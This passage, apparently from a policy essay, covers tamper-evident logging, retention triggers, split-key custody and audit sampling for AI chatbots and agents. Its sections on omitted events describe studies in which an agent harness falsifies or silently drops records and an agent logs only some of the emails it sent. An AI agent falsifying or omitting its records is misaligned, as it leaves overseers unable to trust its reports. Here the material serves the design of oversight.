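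Proposals differ on whether to keep the model's reasoning text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log it, including the plans an agent rejected. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, leave it out of their prototype because it varies between models, it may expose trade secrets, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. A layered store makes this choice easier because a company that has the reasoning text can store it with the content and delete it after 90 days.

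### Who can suspend deletion

Any fixed retention period for logs will be too short for some cases, so Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that a company extends when an investigation needs more time. They also suggest keeping logs longer from the start where an agent helps with financial decisions, can spend a user's money or reads material about weapons.

Anthropic already does part of this under the 30-day rule for its most capable models, because it suspends automatic deletion during a safety investigation or when the law requires it to keep the data. An injured user can't directly set off either exception. A fuller list of triggers might look like this:

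| Trigger | Who can pull it | What it freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports harm | The user, or a relative after a death | The conversation in question |
| The company bans an account over threats of violence | The system, automatically | Everything stored from that account |
| The company files a serious-incident report | The system, automatically | The related logs and content, and a copy of the software as it was |
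| An authority demands preservation | A court, regulator, coroner or police force | Whatever the demand specifies |
| Blocks or complaints rise suddenly | An independent auditor | A random sample from the affected period |

A system can let many more people freeze a record than open it, as Koenig suggested for atrocity evidence. Freezing still needs limits, since a stalker could try to freeze a former partner's chats. The system should accept a user's request only for that user's own conversations, and every freeze should expire unless someone renews it and gives a reason.

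Automatic triggers matter most when the company may be at fault, because its staff might otherwise let an embarrassing record expire. If banning an account had automatically frozen its records, keeping the Tumbler Ridge attacker's earlier chats would not have been left to OpenAI's discretion. But a company could avoid the freeze by banning fewer people.

### How a Merkle tree exposes tampering

A regulator who receives a log entry two years later needs to know that nobody has changed it. A Merkle tree makes this easy to check by combining hashes in pairs until only one, called the root, is left. For a log with four entries, where H is a cryptographic hash and + joins two codes end to end, the steps are:

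- h1 = H(entry 1), h2 = H(entry 2), h3 = H(entry 3), h4 = H(entry 4)
- a = H(h1 + h2) and b = H(h3 + h4)
- root = H(a + b)

If someone alters entry 3, then h3, b and the root all change. If the company sent the root to a regulator on the day it made the log, it can later prove that entry 3 was in the log by supplying entry 3, h4 and a. The regulator computes h3, then b, then the root, and compares the result with the root it received that day. It can do this without seeing the other three entries.

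Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, because 2 to the power of 20 is just over a million. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 640 bytes.

The method fails if only the company holds the root, because it could then alter an entry and recompute everything above it. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, therefore designed their 2009 system around outside auditors. When challenged, and only then, the party that keeps the log has to prove that particular entries are still there and that today's log is consistent with earlier versions. Speed is not an obstacle, since they measured more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits per second on the hardware of the time.

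The main deployment of such logs is on the web. A browser checks that it has reached the right site by verifying the site's certificate, which comes from a recognised authority. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs of these certificates, which anyone can search for certificates that an authority should not have issued. A newer proposal, the IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), adds signatures from other parties who check the log and may keep copies of it. A regulator and a university could sign an AI company's log roots in the same way, and they would receive only hashes, not conversations.

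A hash may not hide a short text, because short texts are easier to guess. Someone who suspects that a prompt was "how to leave my husband" could hash that phrase and look for a match in the log. The system can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it and storing that value with the encrypted content.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a prototype for agents that combines these ideas. Each log entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, forming a chain. The researchers altered a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits but missed the one to the final entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle tree exposed all ten. Detecting an operator who showed different logs to different people required a root published elsewhere. Recording an event typically took about 48 millionths of a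 second and 512 bytes. Most of the test data was synthetic, and the real coding runs they replayed contained only 38 events.

The prototype publishes its roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a similar method for agents' messages and human approvals. Using a blockchain makes sense when two companies in dispute have no third party they both trust, but an AI company with a regulator can send its roots to the regulator instead.

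### Events that never reached the log

A Merkle tree exposes changes to log entries but not events missing from the log. If an agent sends four emails and logs three, the tree built from those three is valid. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that no test of the log alone can rule out such omissions, because an honest agent that sent three emails and a dishonest one that sent four can leave identical logs.

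Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. The agent's signed log passes every check and shows three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which a different team runs, shows four. One unapproved email is enough to refute the firm's claim, so supporting it takes independent evidence that no email is missing from the log.

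In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same problem on real harnesses, the programs that run an agent's tools and also write its record. They made one harness falsify its record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half and inventing a sentence in the other half. The harness's own hash chain passed all 28 records as intact. A separate ledger, which logged the traffic between harness and model from outside, revealed all 28 falsifications.

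In a harder test, Dai and colleagues fixed their rules before the records existed. Comparing the ledger with the record then exposed 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or rewritten text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In five record formats from runs with another model, the comparison exposed 109 of 115 alterations, but the researchers had written some of the exceptions after seeing the data.

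Records can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections, yet the records looked complete. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most, so the results may not hold for agents that work for days.

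The AI company that supplies the model may also keep copies of model calls, which can be used to check the ledger. In one set of runs, the company's copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly. A strict zero-retention contract would rule out this check, a drawback that customers may not have considered.

Companies can also make unlogged events harder to produce. Chrome rejects most website certificates that lack evidence of logging, so an authority gains little by issuing one in secret. A payment service or mail gateway could likewise refuse an agent's request unless it carried a receipt from the log. A chatbot could give the user a receipt, in the form of a short signed code, with each blocked answer. A user whose block was missing from the log could then prove that the company had left it out. This would not help if the company changed an answer without telling the user.

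Most work on agent logs is still prototypes and proposals. *Right to History* (2026) applies the web's public-log model to agents through a system called PunkGo. Zhao and colleagues report that in September 2026 an international standard on AI logging was in its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. The EU's logging duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027, so there is still time to require a second record that the agent does not write.

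### Split keys and deliberate deletion

Encryption protects the stored content only as well as the company protects the key. If one executive holds the key, that person can read the content, hand it over, or lose the key and make the content unreadable. A split key avoids this by dividing the key among five custodians, any three of whom can decrypt the content together. The custodians could be the company, its regulator, a privacy authority, a court officer and a university.

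The usual method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the secret is 7, and the system picks the curve f(x) = 7 + 2x + x², whose value at 0 is the secret. The five custodians each receive one of its values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The first three can recover the secret as 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7, and any other three can do a similar calculation. Two custodians learn nothing, because a parabola through their two points can have any value at 0. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that hides the secret completely.

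The threshold also has to allow for mistakes. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, split the key to its online election among three trustees and required all three shares to compute the result. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, by the security expert Schneier, recounts that one trustee lost his share, so IACR had to hold the vote again. IACR then changed the rule to require only two of the three shares.

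Suppose each custodian has a 5% chance of losing a share over the life of the store. If reading the records takes all three of three shares, they have a 14% chance of becoming unreadable. If it takes any three of five, the chance is about 0.1%. If thieves also had a 5% chance of stealing each share, their chance of getting at least three of the five would be about 0.1% too. These figures assume that losses and thefts are independent, so the custodians should not all use the same software, where one flaw could affect several shares at once.

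Some forms of encryption use one key to encrypt and another to decrypt, so the chatbot's servers can encrypt new items without being able to decrypt old ones. But the company sees the text before encrypting it, so it could still secretly keep another copy.

Encryption also makes deletion more reliable. A large company may have copies of a file on many disks and backup tapes, and finding them all is hard. If the file has its own random key, destroying that key makes every copy unreadable at once. The custodians' shared key encrypts these individual keys, so the system can delete one conversation without affecting the rest. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, covers this method, which is called cryptographic erase. The final version adds guidance on when an organisation can rely on keys that someone else manages.

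Destroying an event's key makes the event unreadable only if no one can calculate the key again. The *Agent Flight Recorder* prototype calculates each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can recreate a destroyed event key. A court that obtained the batch key could also read every event in the batch. Independent random keys avoid both problems but require more storage and bookkeeping. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR.

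Every time the custodians open an item, the system should log who asked, on what authority, and what they saw. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a version of this in use for models under the company's 30-day rule, which still include its latest, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. By default, no staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't change. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive access logs. Anthropic doesn't describe a way for regulators to see these logs, so they would have to trust the company's own account. An access log also can't show what a reviewer did after reading a conversation.

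### Why flagged items are not enough

An archive of only the conversations that a classifier flags would cost less to store, but it would omit the harmful ones the classifier misses. Suppose 1,000 of a service's conversations are harmful and the classifier flags 800 of them. The archive would contain none of the other 200, so an auditor who read all of it would find no misses and might conclude that the classifier catches everything.

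A random sample of the unflagged conversations can reveal the misses, but misses are rare, so the sample has to be large. A sample of 10,000 would contain about two, and the auditor could conclude only that the total was probably between about 25 and 720. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 20, which narrows the range to between 120 and 310. Auditors can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily from conversations that scored just below the limit, as long as they also include some with very low scores and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

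Wrongful blocks are easier to measure, because the auditor samples only from blocked outputs. If reviewers check 10,000 of these at random and find that 2% were harmless, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is:

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0027, or about 0.3 percentage points

The true rate is then probably between 1.7% and 2.3%, or roughly 86,000 to 114,000 wrongful blocks for a company that blocked five million outputs that year. Precision depends on the sample size, so a company with ten times as many blocks does not need a larger sample.

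An overall error rate can still be low when the filter often makes mistakes on one group's content. If 200 of the 10,000 outputs are in Arabic, a 2% error rate among them has a margin of about two points, as large as the rate itself. Auditors need a separate, larger sample of Arabic outputs to measure that rate more precisely. The margin also doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. If two reviewers disagree about 5% of the outputs, their disagreement matters more than the sampling error.

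The company should not know in advance which items the auditor will pick. One way to ensure this is for the company to send out the day's root before the auditor draws random positions in the log. The company must then preserve the items at those positions at once. Copying them on the day of the draw would prevent losses like those from OpenAI's sample in the *New York Times* case.

### One blocked answer, 14 months later

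Suppose that on 3 March 2027 a woman tells a health chatbot that her father may have taken his heart medicine twice, and asks how dangerous a double dose is. The model drafts sound advice, including the dose at which he would need an ambulance. A filter scores the draft 0.93 for self-harm, above its limit of 0.90, and blocks it. She sees an apology and a receipt code. Her father falls seriously ill that night but recovers in hospital.

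The system logs the block as one of a million entries that day, and that evening it sends the log's root to the regulator. It encrypts the conversation and schedules the key to be destroyed on 1 June. On 20 April the woman complains and quotes her receipt. This suspends the key's destruction for two years, and no one has to read the conversation at that point.

In May 2028, after several similar complaints, the regulator asks how the filter handled questions about medicines in March 2027. The log lists 4,000 such blocks. For the woman's case, the company supplies her entry and 20 hashes. From these, the regulator computes the same root it received 14 months earlier, which shows that nobody has changed the time, the score or the filter version since that evening.

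Three custodians then decrypt the conversation, and the access log records this. Hashing the decrypted text with its random value gives the hash in the log entry, so it is the text that the system stored that day. Because the company also kept the old filter, the regulator can run it on the draft again and get 0.93. This check is simpler than rerunning a chatbot, since a filter normally gives the same score to the same text.

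To find out whether the woman's case was isolated, the regulator needs the other blocked answers, but the company has deleted most of them on schedule. It kept a 1% random sample, which contains 40 answers. Reviewers judge that the filter blocked six of these wrongly, or 15%, and the true rate probably lies between 7% and 29%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that her case was not isolated and to justify a closer look at the filter.

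If she had never complained, the regulator would still have had the entry and the score, but almost certainly not the text. Under their default retention periods, OpenAI's API and Google Cloud would normally have deleted the text too. Anthropic would have kept it under its two-year rule if the company's systems had flagged it as a violation.

### Surveillance and breaches

A store of blocked conversations contains many of the questions people most want to keep private. A government could demand the names of everyone whose questions about abortion, drugs or protests triggered a filter. Custodians can refuse to open conversations in bulk, and some can be based in other countries, but a government that controls three of the five custodians can read everything.

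The log is also sensitive, because five blocks for self-harm content at three in the morning reveal a lot about a person, even without the blocked text. Deleting the link between a user's code and name after 90 days reduces the risk, though someone who knows when a friend was online might still recognise them from the pattern. OpenAI's plan to receive only the type and severity of a suspected problem exposes less about users, but gives a regulator less to check.

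Any store of conversations can leak, so it matters how much it holds. A service with ten million conversations a day that kept them all for three years would hold about 11 billion. Suppose it instead kept blocked conversations, 0.5% of the total, for 90 days, and kept random samples of 1% of blocked conversations and 0.1% of all conversations for three years. It would then hold about 16 million, nearly 700 times fewer. This collection would still be more sensitive than an average sample of chats, so the content needs a split key as well as a short retention period.

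### Weapons information and illegal images

Some blocked answers are dangerous in themselves. A store of drafts about nerve agents would be worth stealing, and a regulator rarely needs the instructions to judge whether the filter worked. The company can keep the prompt, the score and the hash, ask a cleared expert to write a short assessment of the draft, and then destroy the draft. Nobody will be able to settle a later dispute that depends on exactly what the model wrote, but that loss is acceptable when the instructions could be used to kill thousands of people.

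Under the US reporting system, a national centre already keeps images of child sexual abuse. An ordinary evidence store, with a university among its custodians, should not hold these images, but it can keep the prompt, the account code and a record that the company made the report.

### Cost and company control

Storing text costs very little. At 512 bytes each, a billion log entries take up about half a terabyte, and three copies would cost around $30 a month at the price assumed earlier for evidence lockers. Keeping a second record requires more storage. Dai and colleagues' ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the agents' own records, and took up 2.78 times as much in the form they stored it.

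Reviewing blocked outputs costs more than storing them. If two reviewers each spend two minutes on each of 10,000 blocked outputs, the audit takes about 670 hours of work. That would be a small burden for a large AI company but a significant one for a firm with five employees. Smaller firms could share an auditor or check fewer outputs. A sample of 1,000 would still be enough to estimate a 2% error rate to within about 0.9 percentage points.

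Even with outside custodians, the company runs the servers, writes the log and could destroy a key early. The log would reveal early destruction, because it shows when each deletion was due, but it could not restore the conversation. If a custodian holds a second copy of the encrypted content and its locked keys, the company can delete its own copy without destroying the evidence. Someone other than the company also has to decide who gets access. If the company can veto every request, the other safeguards protect the record mainly for the company's own use.

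### When deletion is the better choice

Most conversations should expire. A chat is unlikely to help anyone later if no filter acted on it, nobody complained about it and the sample did not include it, and keeping it leaves the user exposed. Most repeated spam should expire too, because a few examples and a count are as useful as 50,000 copies.

Deletion is also better when no custodian could protect the record. A small service that advises dissidents or people fleeing violent partners may have to obey the police its users fear, or may lack the staff to keep intruders out. It should keep counts and software versions but delete the conversations, even though some of its own mistakes will then never be discovered.

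Fake sexual images of real people are a harder case, because the victim may want both a prosecution and the image destroyed. The prompt, the account details and a hash of the image are often enough evidence for the company to destroy the image once the police have what they need. A victim who does not want to pursue the case should normally decide what happens to the image. The person who requested it should not have that right, and neither should the company if it may be held responsible for letting the image through.
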